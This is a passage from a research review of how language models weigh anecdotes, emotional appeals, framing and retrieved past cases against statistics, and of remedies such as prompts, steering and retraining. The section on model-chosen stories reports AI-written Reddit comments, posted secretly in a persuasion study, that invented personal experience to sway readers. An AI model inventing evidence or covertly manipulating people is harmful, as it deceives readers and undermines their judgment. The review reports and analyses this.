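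Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two groups. But reasoning models also work at length before they answer, and this alone might improve their choices. In the Olmo pair, the conversational version started from an early checkpoint of the reasoning version, so some of the difference may come from what conversational training removed. Later training on human preferences had no systematic effect on either version. Li and Rui suspected that this kind of training causes base-rate neglect. These results don't support that suspicion, although they come from choices between gambles, which is a different task.

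### Lists of past outcomes

People often learn about a policy from a series of cases rather than from stated probabilities. Ge and colleagues imitated this by replacing the odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, drawn at random according to those odds. For instance, a 70% chance of $100 might become a list of fifteen payoffs of $100 and five of nothing.

The leading reasoning models changed only moderately when lists replaced stated odds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the most among them. The conversational models moved much further from the benchmark, while people moved closer to it. Smaller open reasoning models mostly did badly with lists, despite doing well with stated odds. For gains, the decisiveness of Qwen2.5's mathematical version fell from 1,000 to 7. Training that helps a model calculate with a stated probability evidently doesn't necessarily help it estimate one from examples.

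Short lists can mislead even a careful reader. An option that pays 7 one time in ten will pay nothing in about 12% of lists of 20 outcomes, and someone who saw such a list would be right to avoid the option. But all the models read lists produced in the same way, so the shortness of the lists cannot explain why conversational models changed so much more than the leading reasoning models.

This is the part of the three studies closest to learning from anecdotes, but the lists were much easier to learn from than news. They included every outcome, not just the shocking ones, so a model only had to count to estimate the odds. Someone reading a murder story sees one case without the others needed to estimate how common such cases are.

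### Why reasoning models look stable in one study and not in the other

Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the stable models in Ge and colleagues' experiment, but its advice changed in 32.6% of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons. GPT-5's advice changed in 33.4% of those comparisons, while its successor, GPT-5.1, was stable in Ge and colleagues' experiment.

Reasoning seems to make models less sensitive to wording. Knipper and colleagues found that two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, were less affected by framing than other models of similar size, though they had no comparable advantage on the other biases. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-VL-235B wrote out visible reasoning and still changed its advice in 21.6% of comparisons, the lowest rate of the seven models. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much reasoning they allowed GPT-5 or Gemini.

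A possible explanation is that a model can calculate the answer to the gambles but not to the requests for advice. Anyone who wants the larger average payoff should always take the 80% chance of winning 5,000. Whether to put $8,000 into a friend's startup depends on how badly the user would miss the money and how much the business could return, and the prompt gives neither. Zhang and colleagues accept that some variation may be justified when the user's preferences are missing.

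This would explain why the advice could change and why "uncertain" is so often involved, but not why 92% of the changes made the advice less favourable under loss wording. The same information is missing from both versions, so a model could answer "uncertain" to both. The wording itself must therefore have contributed to the changes.

The models may have treated a mention of failure as a sign that the user was worried, and models do respond to such signs. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude 67 cases of patients with brain aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. No model declined to commit itself when the prompt described the patient in the third person. All three sometimes did when the patient spoke in the first person, and Claude did so in 13 cases when the patient also expressed anxiety about treatment.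 Zhang and colleagues' users also wrote in the first person. But worry made Claude less likely to commit itself, whereas the most common change in Zhang and colleagues' data was from "uncertain" to a firm "no". Inferred worry is therefore at best part of the explanation.

The answer format also matters. Ge and colleagues allowed only two answers, so a small shift in a model's leaning would often leave its choice unchanged. Zhang and colleagues included "uncertain" as an option. When only switches between "yes" and "no" are counted, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its answer in 0.21% of their comparisons and GPT-5 in 1.47%. Both models might still be inconsistent without the "uncertain" option, because they would have to choose an answer in doubtful cases and might do so based on the wording.

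*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports a hidden shift of this kind in Jev, a model that returns a choice along with a probability for each option. In a revised version of a standard framing problem, Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 trials, whatever the wording. But loss wording lowered the probability it gave the risky option by about 11 points on average, the reverse of the usual effect in people.

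Much of the conflict between the two experiments arises because they were different tests. Ge and colleagues changed the outcomes and rewarded calculation, while Zhang and colleagues changed the wording of a personal decision. Similar tests give conflicting results in people too. *All framing effects are not created equal* reports low agreement between two classic measures of framing, one based on written scenarios and the other on gambles.

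Having a calculable answer may keep reasoning models stable, but this explanation, though plausible, is untested. Chandramouli and Gernand's outbreak problem would be a good test because both options save 200 people on average, so calculating the average cannot settle the choice. They did not try it on reasoning models. If such models changed their answers with the wording there but stayed stable on gambles with unequal payoffs, that would support the explanation. Researchers could also add the investor's finances and attitude to risk to the startup question and see whether the advice still changed.

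### From wording to stories

None of the three studies gave a model a story about a particular person, and a model's sensitivity to wording is a poor guide to how it will respond to such a story. Rewording a risk adds no facts, so a systematic change of advice in response needs some justification. Stories usually contain new facts, which are sometimes a good reason to change one's mind, as with the five clotting cases.

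A model can also be prone to one error and not another. In Wang and Redelmeier's study, GPT-4 gave very different advice on surgery depending on the wording, but it interpreted a screening test almost perfectly whether the disease was common or rare. Conversely, a reasoning model might give the same advice for "80% appear" and "20% do not", but still overestimate the risk after reading about one defendant who fled and killed someone.

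The risks in these experiments were also much larger than those in many policy debates. The smallest probability in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios was 20%, and none of the three studies tested a risk as small as the one in 1,000 in the bail example.

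## When a story and a statistic meet in a policy decision

The ideal experiment would give a model a policy proposal, reliable statistics that support one verdict, and a case that supports the opposite one. Some trials would present the case vividly, for instance with a photograph of a released defendant's victim, and others would give the same facts in a plain sentence. Any systematic difference in the model's advice would come from vividness alone.

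Nobody appears to have tested how a language model weighs an anecdote against a statistic when judging a policy. Psychologists have compared the effects of the two on people. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) cites Freling and colleagues (2020) for the finding that anecdotes shape opinions more than statistics do on emotionally engaging topics. Raiyan had models divide money between a named child and a general fund, but that experiment, covered in the next section, tests choices about giving rather than judgments of policy.

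The closest materials come from *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a study of whether models tell users what they want to hear. In one scenario, a state moves 40% of its non-violent offenders from long prison terms to rehabilitation. Reoffending among participants falls by 22%, while reported property crime rises by 15%. A first-person text then argues for one side, but in the published examples the writer gives an opinion about the results without describing a particular offender or victim.

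A story can dominate a model's answer because the user tells it, a search returns it, or the model chooses it as an illustration. Researchers have measured how models respond to emotional users and to retrieved arguments and past cases. They have also counted vivid examples in comments that models wrote to persuade people. None of these studies set a story against a statistic and varied only how vivid the story was.

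### When the user tells the story

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had one model try to change another's mind over ten rounds of conversation about moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns. The persuader used a single technique each time, such as giving relevant facts ("information") or encouraging the other model to take someone's perspective ("empathy"). GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7% of cases with information and 65.7% with empathy.

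GPT-5's similar rates under information and empathy may reflect a tendency to yield to sustained argument of any kind. It also changed its position in 61% to 64% of cases under the other three techniques, which appealed to values, social norms and the views of prominent people. Three other models changed their positions less often, and their rates under information and empathy were within about two points of each other. The persuader also composed its own messages, so an appeal to empathy could have contained facts. Few moral dilemmas depend on how common something is, so the result is weak evidence about whether empathy can outweigh a base rate.

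Emotion without facts seems to persuade models less than it persuades people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. The study paired each of 3,016 successful replies with an unsuccessful one. Eight models then played the original poster and judged each reply. Only about 60 replies relied solely on emotion. These had persuaded 42% of the human posters, but they persuaded the models 24% of the time on average.

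When a reply combined emotion with a claim to credibility, the models were slightly easier to persuade than people (49% against 43%), though this group was also small. Credibility here included personal experience, expertise and authoritative sources. If a murder victim's mother writes to an assistant, her account combines emotion with personal experience, so a model that resists purely emotional appeals might still give it too much weight.

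*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) comes closer to changing only the emotion. It kept the facts of a decision the same and added distress to the user's messages. Across six commercial models, the average score for endorsing a premature decision rose from 27.9 to 41.8. Gemini Pro's score rose by about 25 points, while Claude Opus showed no significant change. However, the distress was about the user's own decision, and a model might respond differently to someone upset about a crime against a stranger.

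Emotional wording may matter less when a question has a definite answer. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that stronger emotional language changed accuracy on medical exam questions only slightly and in no consistent direction. By contrast, *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that emotional context shifted seven models' ratings of how acceptable an action was, with larger shifts in smaller models. Human raters showed no such systematic shift. Policy advice usually involves both factual questions, such as what the reoffending rate is, and questions with no correct answer, such as how much risk is worth accepting.

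A personal account can also backfire. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), models acted as jurors and gave verdicts with and without a statement from the defendant. The statement often changed nothing, and more models became harsher than became more lenient. One defendant, charged over a murder weapon, said she had wanted to protect her family from retaliation. Such a statement gives a reason for sympathy but may also confirm what she did, so a harsher verdict could be a response to those facts.

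### Argument and rhetoric in legal decisions

A story can persuade through its facts or through how it is told. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tried to separate the two in legal argument. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups then decided the cases.

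Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so each would have won about half the time if the judge had ignored the arguments. The stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of cases on average, depending on the judge, and the strongest advocate won 63% to 91% against the weakest.

Suttle and Lillis reasoned that if these wins came from better legal points, weaker advocates should catch up once they had a summary of the points that the real lawyers had made. The gap between advocates narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount. In a second test, an advocate argued against itself, and only one side had the summary. That side won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Only one of the eight results was significant by itself, and the eight are not independent because they involved just two advocates. The content of an argument probably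 matters, but these tests don't show how much of the stronger advocates' success came from style.

Human experts did not provide a firm standard either. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on the more persuasive one in 100 pairs (about 90 would be expected from guessing). Order had a much clearer effect on the model judges. Switching which side appeared first changed the verdict in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model.

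Suttle and Lillis did not compare arguments that had the same content but different styles. Their advocates also argued about law and seldom had to answer competing statistics.

### When a search returns past cases

Organisations that use models to decide claims often show them similar past cases alongside the written policy. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how these cases affect the decision.

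In one example, a guest asks Airbnb for a refund because the hot water runs out after about ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that do not work but excludes minor inconveniences. Without any past claims to refer to, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six decisions. The researchers then added three past claims that differed from the request in only a few facts. Some deserved denial under the policy, such as one from guests who had left the hot tap running for an hour, and others deserved approval, such as one from a guest who had no running water at all. The researchers either labelled the past claims as approved or denied, or left out the decision.

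They repeated this for 65 borderline requests under policies from nine companies and agencies. DeepSeek approved 51.5% of requests when given no past cases. The table shows its approval rate when given three.

| Decision recorded for the past claims | Past claims deserved approval | Past claims deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Denied | 6.4% | 32.1% |

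Changing the recorded decision from denial to approval raised the approval rate by 39.1 points on average. The facts of the other claims had the opposite effect. With no decisions shown, a request did worse beside deserving claims than beside undeserving ones. For example, DeepSeek's response described ten minutes of hot water as a minor inconvenience when other guests had no water.

Some of this is sensible. If Airbnb has refunded guests who used up the hot water themselves, a guest with a small tank has an even better claim. If it has refused guests who had no water, his claim looks hopeless. These two situations produced the highest and lowest rates in the table. Past decisions can also show how an organisation interprets a vague phrase such as "minor inconvenience". The 24-point difference in the middle row is harder to justify, because a past claim with no recorded decision sets no precedent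 and the model's instructions were to apply the written criteria.

Warnings reduced the effect of the recorded decisions but did not eliminate it. In a separate run, the effect was 39.0 points without a warning, 21.8 with a warning that past decisions might be wrong, and 29.1 with an instruction not to rely on them.

Yao and colleagues also tested six Claude and GPT models. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna followed the recorded decisions, while Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no detectable tendency to do so. The facts of the past claims affected all six models, with approval rates 13 to 41 percentage points lower when those claims were deserving than when they were undeserving.

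Three people judged 40 of the requests from the written policy alone and reached a consensus on whether to approve or deny 39. The policy did not directly settle 35 of the 40, so their answers are a benchmark for judgment more than a set of correct answers. Compared with when it saw no past cases, DeepSeek agreed with them 20.5 percentage points more often when the recorded decisions matched their answer and 18.6 points less often when the decisions contradicted it.

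Even accurate records of past cases made the largest models agree with the human answer less often. GPT-6.1 Sol matched the human answer 94.9% of the time with no past cases. When a keyword search supplied similar claims with the correct decisions, its agreement fell by 15.4 points, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell by 19.7.

The past claims were short fact sheets with no emotional detail, and they were not set against any statistic. The results still suggest that a striking case may not affect every decision in the same way. A report of a murder might make a model harsher about the release programme as a whole but more lenient towards a shoplifter who seems harmless by comparison. Yao and colleagues tested only decisions about individual requests.

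### When a search returns arguments

Earlier research on retrieved evidence used ordinary web pages. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) asked models questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, gave them two passages with opposite answers, and measured how often a model sided with each. Adding scientific references or a neutral tone did not make a passage more convincing, and sometimes made it less so. Adding a sentence to say that the passage was about the question made it more convincing.

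If relevance counts for that much, a news report about a murder by a released defendant might influence a model more than a national table of crime rates, simply because it matches the user's question more closely. Wan and colleagues did not test this, and the models they used, including LLaMA-2 and GPT-4, are now old.

Later evidence is mixed. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models were more confident and more accurate with experimental evidence than with observational evidence, though stronger evidence did not help in every comparison. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MillStone*, gave nine models published arguments on 107 disputed issues. All the models changed their stance on many issues, but in 38.6% of model-issue pairs, at least 95% of the initial answers took the same side. Every model given the full test also had some issues on which one-sided arguments did not change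 its stance.

Triedman and Shmatikov cite a finding by Aggarwal and colleagues that adding statistics and quotations to a page raises its rank in search systems that use language models. Statistics may therefore make a page more prominent, which would put anecdotes at a disadvantage. Triedman and Shmatikov did not themselves separate stories from statistics.

A retrieved text can also influence a model through parts that don't directly address the question. Geng and colleagues had models read long political works and then answer survey questions. In an analysis of ten questions and two models, blanking out the sentences most relevant to a question did not consistently reduce how much the reading changed the answers.

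### Individual cases or a count

*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) found that two larger models responded more to new observations given as a count than to the same observations written out one by one. For Qwen3-32B, the slope relating its estimate to the new evidence was 0.45 to 0.51 for a count and 0.22 to 0.27 for a list. If models overweighted individual cases as such, the list should have had the larger effect. However, the observations were plain outcomes, so a memorable case might still have more influence.

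Models can also work out a proportion from separate statements. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), models read positive and negative statements about two groups. When both groups had the same number of statements, the models favoured the group with the larger share of positive ones in seven of eight settings. They did less well with suggestive coincidences, such as a surge of emails before a promotion, where they could tell stronger evidence from weaker but rated a hidden connection too highly when the evidence was ambiguous.

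### When the model chooses the story

The best evidence on the stories that models choose comes from AI-written comments that University of Zurich researchers secretly posted on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView between November 2024 and March 2025. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of these comments. They classified 43.8% as relying on availability, meaning the comments used memorable examples in place of frequencies, and found that 20.4% drew broad conclusions from very few cases.

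In one comment written by a language model, the writer claimed to work in tech and to have met construction workers who could explain social issues better than most political analysts. A language model has never met anyone, so this evidence was invented. Inventing evidence is the most extreme form of case selection, because the writer can produce whatever example suits the argument.

The researchers told the models to persuade and not to prioritise ethics, and another model picked the best of 16 drafts for each comment, so these rates do not describe ordinary assistants. The comments relied more on outside sources and less on personal experience than human replies on the forum did.

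A story in a model's answer can mislead the reader even if the model's estimate is sound. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) found that people were worse at detecting fallacies after a model had added emotional framing, including storytelling and vivid language. No one appears to have measured how often an assistant answers a neutral question about bail with an anecdote when a rate would be more informative.

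## What makes the effects larger or smaller

Developers can train a model to respond differently to stories, and the people who deploy it can change its input. Nobody appears to have tested either remedy on stories about policy, so the available evidence comes from Raiyan's donation experiments and from studies of wording and probability.

### Training to be an assistant

Raiyan has usable results from both a pretrained-only and an instruction-tuned version of only one model, Llama 3 70B. The preference for the named child was larger in the instruction-tuned version (*d* = 1.38) than in the pretrained-only version (*d* = 0.47). Raiyan concludes that training on human preferences amplifies the effect, because human raters reward answers that sound empathetic.

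In dollars, the two versions barely differ. The pretrained-only version gave the named child 86 cents more, and the instruction-tuned version gave 99 cents more. The *d* tripled mainly because the tuned model's answers varied less. These figures imply a typical spread of about $1.83 before tuning and $0.72 after. At temperature 0.7, the only setting at which Raiyan lists both versions, the gaps were 75 and 80 cents. The tuned model's preference may be stronger than this suggests, because it always gave the named child the full $5, which was the maximum.

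Raiyan also cites the two versions of Llama 3 8B and the two GPT-OSS models. The pretrained-only Llama 3 8B produced few readable answers and the tuned version gave $5 every time, so that pair is uninformative. GPT-OSS-120B strongly favoured the named child and GPT-OSS-20B did not, but both models have had assistant training, and they differ in size. Raiyan infers that the larger one is more deeply "aligned", but has no separate evidence for this.

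One pair of models is weak evidence for a general claim about training. Instruction tuning also involves more than human preferences, and Raiyan accepts that differences in data and in other stages of training could explain the results. Other research is mixed. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Itzhak and colleagues in which instruction tuning amplified certain biases, whereas Ge and colleagues found that preference training had no systematic effect on choices between gambles.

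### Models that reason at length

Raiyan's second claim about training is that reasoning models reverse the effect and give more in response to figures, citing GPT-5.2, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Opus 4.6. But Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro are reasoning models too, and they have three of the five largest preferences for the named child. In the list of models, Raiyan labels only DeepSeek R1 a reasoning model and puts GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in the "flagship" category with Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The claim therefore seems to rest on sorting the models after seeing their results.

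The best evidence for the claim is a comparison between DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which Raiyan does not make explicitly. DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained model but trained R1 much more heavily to reason. V3 gave the named child 71 cents more, while R1 gave the child 30 cents less. However, this reversal disappeared at temperature 0, where R1 gave $2.80 in both cases.

Ge and colleagues' finding about mathematical training and gambles may not apply to donations, because a model can't calculate which gift is better from the descriptions of Rokia and the famine.

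### Asking for written reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting can be tested without retraining anything. Raiyan gave the models one of three instructions to think "step-by-step" before answering, or no such instruction:

- The standard version asked about the situation, the impact of the donation, how many people it could help, and "the most effective use of charitable dollars".
- The empathetic version asked how the victims feel, what they suffer each day, and how the donation would change their lives.
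- The utilitarian version asked about lives saved per dollar, cost-effectiveness and how to maximise total welfare.

| Instruction | Gift to named child | Gift in response to figures | Difference | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | +$0.17 | 0.15 |
| Standard | $3.26 | $2.84 | +$0.42 | 0.41 |
| Empathetic | $3.51 | $3.22 | +$0.29 | 0.28 |
| Utilitarian | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 | −0.05 |

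The standard instruction nearly tripled the effect. Raiyan had expected it to reduce the effect, because people who had just done arithmetic gave less to Rokia in Small and colleagues' experiments. Raiyan suggests that emotion builds up as the model writes, with each step adding to the emotional justification in the one before. Raiyan did not check this against the models' written reasoning and describes it as a hypothesis for later work.

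The results fit that hypothesis poorly. If emotional reasoning widened the gap, the instruction to dwell on suffering should have widened it most. That instruction produced the largest gifts to the named child, but it raised the other gifts almost as much. The gap was smaller than under the standard instruction.

A simpler explanation is that the models followed the standard instruction, which was to focus on the impact of the donation. Only Rokia's description includes that impact. This would explain why gifts to the child rose by 26 cents while gifts in response to the figures rose by one cent.

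It is also unclear how much step-by-step reasoning took place. Models were told to think before choosing, but the required format put the donation first, so a model that followed it exactly wrote its reasons after its choice. Reasoning models could still have worked through the steps before replying, but for the others the instruction may have acted mostly as a hint about what mattered.

The models also differed widely, which the averages do not show. Under the standard instruction, GPT-OSS-20B strongly favoured the figures (*d* = −1.10) and Granite 3.3 8B made no distinction. Llama 3 70B Instruct had a *d* of 6.37, but Raiyan rightly calls this an artefact. The model gave every named child $5, so the spread used as the divisor in *d* was almost zero.

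The utilitarian instruction removed the pooled gap, mainly by raising gifts to the statistical victims from $2.83 to $3.23. People in Small and colleagues' study instead became consistent by giving Rokia less. Raiyan recommends that organisations put a similar instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message.

That advice may be sound, but the experiment gives it limited support. Neither description gives the cost of saving a life, so a model asked for lives per dollar has to recall a figure or make one up. The pooled gap was only 17 cents to begin with. Raiyan gives no breakdown by model for this instruction, so the average may hide strong preferences in both directions, as it did in the basic experiment.

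### Teaching a model about the effect

Raiyan also adapted the lesson that Small and colleagues gave their participants. Before the model chose a donation, Raiyan gave it a description of the tendency that contrasted people's donations for Jessica McClure with their weaker reaction to the thousands of children who will die in car accidents in the coming year.

The lesson left gifts to the named child unchanged and lowered gifts to the statistical victims by 18 cents, so the gap widened from $0.36 to $0.54. This is nearly the reverse of the human result, in which people cut their gifts to Rokia and not to the others, though Raiyan describes it as a close replication. Only GPT-OSS-20B responded as people had.

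The instruction to answer "as a person would" may explain the drop, because the lesson described how people behave. A model playing an ordinary person would have reason to give less after reading that statistics "seldom evoke such strong reactions". The lesson included no instruction to avoid the tendency, though a gap also remained with another text that did include one.

The 18-cent change is also no larger than the variation between experiments. Raiyan used almost the same prompt, without any remedy, as the starting point for three of them. With that prompt, the named child's advantage was 36 cents in the experiment that tested the lesson but only 16 or 17 cents in the other two. Since near-identical prompts gave results about 20 cents apart, the 18-cent change is weak evidence of an effect.

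Raiyan reports that the lesson failed even though 94.5% of the models could identify and define the effect. The published question asks whether the model is aware of "the identifiable victim effect" and whether this influenced its answer. A model can answer "yes" to the first part without being able to define the effect, so the contrast between knowing about the effect and avoiding it is weaker than the 94.5% figure suggests.

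### Warm-up tasks

In another experiment, the models first completed one of two short exercises. In one, they solved five arithmetic problems, such as calculating the change from $10 after buying eight apples. In the other, they gave one-word emotional responses to five prompts, such as the word "baby" and a sunset over the ocean.

The models gave the named child $3.35 after the exercise on feelings and $2.84 after the arithmetic (*d* = 0.51). When shown the figures instead, they gave only slightly more after the exercise on feelings than after the arithmetic (*d* = 0.09). Small and colleagues had found the same pattern in people, so this is the experiment in which the models behaved most like the human participants.

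For a language model, though, the content of the exercise may matter more than the kind of thinking it calls for. Words about babies, home and loved ones are close in meaning to a story about a child and her family. An exercise about feelings toward traffic or tax returns would test whether emotion in general has the same effect.

Every model did one of the two exercises, so the experiment cannot show whether arithmetic lowered the gifts to Rokia or the exercise on feelings raised them. Raiyan's summary table of remedies lists arithmetic as reducing the effect from a baseline of 0.51 to 0.08, but in the text, 0.51 is the difference in gifts to the named child between the two exercises. Other averages in the paper imply that the named child's advantage was roughly 8 cents after arithmetic and 50 cents after the exercise on feelings. Without an exercise, it ranged from 16 to 36 cents in the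 other experiments. Arithmetic may therefore have helped somewhat, but much of the apparent improvement probably comes from comparing arithmetic with an exercise that made the gap larger.

In the same table, the lesson about the effect reduces *d* from 0.35 to 0.19, which contradicts the reported widening of the gap. The 0.19 appears to be in the wrong place, because it matches the size of the fall in gifts to statistical victims. Anyone choosing a remedy from the table alone would conclude that teaching had nearly halved the effect.

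### The child and the fund side by side

Joint evaluation means judging two options together instead of each alone. It might reduce the effect, because a donor who sees both causes can compare them. Raiyan cites Kogut and Ritov's finding that people's preference for a single victim over a group reverses when they see the two together.

In Raiyan's version, each model had $5 to divide between Rokia, a general fund for a food crisis "affecting millions", and itself. On average, the models gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28, and kept $1.31. (These add up to $5.06. Raiyan attributes the extra six cents to rounding, but rounding three averages to the nearest cent cannot add that much.) Rokia received about two thirds of what the models gave away.

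Raiyan nevertheless lists joint evaluation among the remedies that work, because it halved the effect from a *d* of 0.14 to 0.07. The 0.14 compares gifts to Rokia alone with gifts in response to statistics alone. The 0.07 instead compares gifts to Rokia alone with the average gift of $2.85 in the joint condition, so it doesn't measure whether the models favoured Rokia over the fund when they saw both.

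Rokia's advantage was 16 cents when the models saw the causes separately and $1.19 when they divided a shared budget between them. The second result rules out the explanation that models favour the named child only because they never see the alternative. It does not show that the preference is seven times as strong, because a donor with a slight preference may reasonably put most of a shared budget into the favoured cause.

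As with the separate gifts, the division isn't clearly a mistake, because the model has far more information about what its money would do for Rokia. A better test would include the number of children a dollar would feed through each route.

### Remedies for changes of wording

The effects of wording were easier to reduce. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways to reduce them in their smaller test of three models, whose advice had differed between gain and loss wording in 34.2% of comparisons.

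The first method stated both probabilities in a common form, so that a prompt with a 60% chance of success also mentioned the 40% chance of failure. The advice then differed in only 6.7% of comparisons, which is no more than chance variation would produce. The second method kept the original wording but added an instruction to work out the missing probability and base the advice on the underlying odds. With this method, the share of comparisons in which the advice differed fell to 22.8%.

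Risk ratings followed the same pattern. Loss wording had raised them by 0.36 points on the five-point scale. The difference disappeared when the prompt included both probabilities and fell to 0.15 points with the instruction.

The first method succeeds partly because it puts the same two probabilities in the same form in both versions, which leaves little of the original difference for the model to respond to. It doesn't make the model less sensitive to one-sided wording elsewhere. It is still useful, because software could add the missing probability before the question reaches the model. Zhang and colleagues caution that stable advice can still be bad.

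In *DeFrame*, a study of stereotypes, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) had models do the rewording themselves. A model may reject the claim that men are more rational than women but accept that women are more emotional than men. In their method, the model answers a question, receives the same question in the opposite wording, writes guidelines for a fair answer, and then revises its first answer.

The tests covered eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Without the method, bias on one set of questions was on average twice as large under negative wording as under positive wording. The method reduced this difference by 92% and overall bias by 93%. Several older prompting methods reduced bias on average but not the difference between wordings, and some widened it.

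The questions in that set leave out the facts needed to choose between two people, so "unknown" is always the correct answer. A method that made models more cautious about everything would also score well. Someone advising a legislature on bail can't reply "unknown" to every question, so the 92% figure may be of little use for judging policy advice. The extra steps also make each answer slower and more expensive.

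### Roles, procedures and warnings

Giving models a role in one sentence had a small effect in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. Bini and colleagues told twelve models to think of themselves as "a rational investor" who follows expected utility theory. The share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3.3 points on questions about beliefs. The increase on belief questions, which are the ones relevant to base rates, was only marginally significant. Telling the models to act as ordinary retail investors lowered the share of rational answers about preferences by 3.9 points and made no clear difference to answers about beliefs.

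Adding more guidance did not help. On three questions about risky choices, Bini and colleagues combined the role with a four-step procedure: list the possible outcomes, assign each a utility, multiply each utility by the outcome's probability, and add the results. This did no better than the role alone. They also tried summarizing how people depart from expected utility and then instructing the models to avoid those mistakes. Rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like answers rose by about 20%.

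Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. The summary may also have given the model the pattern it was meant to prevent, since most of its text describes typical human choices and only the last sentence tells the model to do otherwise. Raiyan's lesson had the same weakness and lacked even a final sentence against the tendency.

Huang and colleagues tested a general instruction to think carefully, rely on objective facts and evaluate all options fairly. They counted an answer as accurate if it matched the one the model gave when the question contained nothing to trigger a bias. With the instruction, accuracy across 30 biases of judgment fell by 4.4 points. It rose by 6.6 points for framing but fell for other biases, most of all on questions about whether to take a smaller reward sooner (down 21 points). They published only the five best and five worst results, and base-rate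 neglect is in neither group, so its change must lie between a loss of 11.6 points and a gain of 4.5.

### Changing the model itself

Activation steering alters a model's internal activity while it answers, instead of adding instructions. Huang and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B pairs of prompts, one encouraging a mental shortcut and the other discouraging it. They averaged the difference in internal activity across the pairs, then subtracted a multiple of that average as each model worked on new questions.

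Steering reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. It barely lowered Llama's performance on 25 tests of general ability, but the steering for biases of judgment lowered Qwen's by 19 points.

The method probably did not find anything specific to each bias. Subtracting a random pattern of activity also reduced bias, and the learned patterns did only 1.6% better. A pattern learned from one family of biases worked about as well on another family. Steering may simply disturb the model enough to change its usual answers, which would also explain the damage to Qwen.

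One of these patterns is relevant to anecdotes. It came from prompts about events that are easy to recall because they are "vivid, recent, or emotionally striking". The prompts either encouraged the model to treat such events as common or discouraged it from doing so. But Huang and colleagues measured the pattern's effect on an unrelated problem, whether a model picks the better of two chatbot replies regardless of which comes first, so the result doesn't show whether steering makes a model less responsive to vivid cases.

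Further training is a more permanent option. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) trained models to give the same answer to different phrasings of a question, without using the correct answers. For each question, they collected the model's answers to between 4 and 15 phrasings. If more than half agreed, they treated the majority answer as correct and trained the model to give it to every phrasing. They also moved the model's answer probabilities on the remaining phrasings towards those on the phrasings where it had chosen the majority answer most confidently.

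On 11 ordinary language datasets, agreement between phrasings rose by 11.62% and a standard measure of accuracy rose by 8.94%. The gains usually carried over to datasets the model had not trained on, where accuracy rose in 74 of 80 combinations and agreement rose in 64.

The method depends on the majority answer being right. Hejabi and colleagues justify this by noting that a model's consistent answers are more often correct than its scattered ones. That holds for many language tasks, but not when the model makes a systematic error. GPT-4o put the chance that Adam studied veterinary science at 44%, when its own estimate of the base rate was 2%. If GPT-4o gave a similar answer to every phrasing, this training would reinforce the mistake. The training also wouldn't help if a scenario had one gain version and one loss version and the model gave different advice for each, because neither answer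 would have a majority.

### Why warnings do less than better information

Of these remedies, warnings about a bias have worked worst. The lesson on named victims widened the gap it described, the summary of human errors made choices less rational, and a general call for objectivity lowered accuracy, according to most of the available evidence. Instructions that specified what to work out did better. Asking about lives per dollar closed the gap in donations, and in Li and Rui's experiment, asking GPT-4o to "compute" a probability instead of "indicate" it made the model use the base rate. Putting both probabilities in the prompt produced the largest and clearest improvement.

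This ranking is tentative because only Zhang and colleagues compared changing the information with giving an instruction on the same questions. It also has exceptions. Bini and colleagues' four-step procedure specified exactly what to work out but had no effect, and presenting Rokia alongside the fund changed the information without removing the preference for her.

Still, the pattern has a plausible explanation. Many of these errors arise when a prompt leaves something out, such as the other half of a probability, the size of a group or what a donation would achieve. A warning doesn't supply the missing information, so the model has to identify and supply it. When Li and Rui told GPT-4o to apply Bayes' rule to Adam, it used a base rate that his description seemed to have inflated.

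A story about a murder by a released defendant leaves out how many people the programme released, how many of them committed serious violence, and how the case came to light. An organisation could have its software look up these facts and place them beside the story before the model answers, which would give the model information that a warning against vivid stories would not.

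## What calibration means for advice on risk

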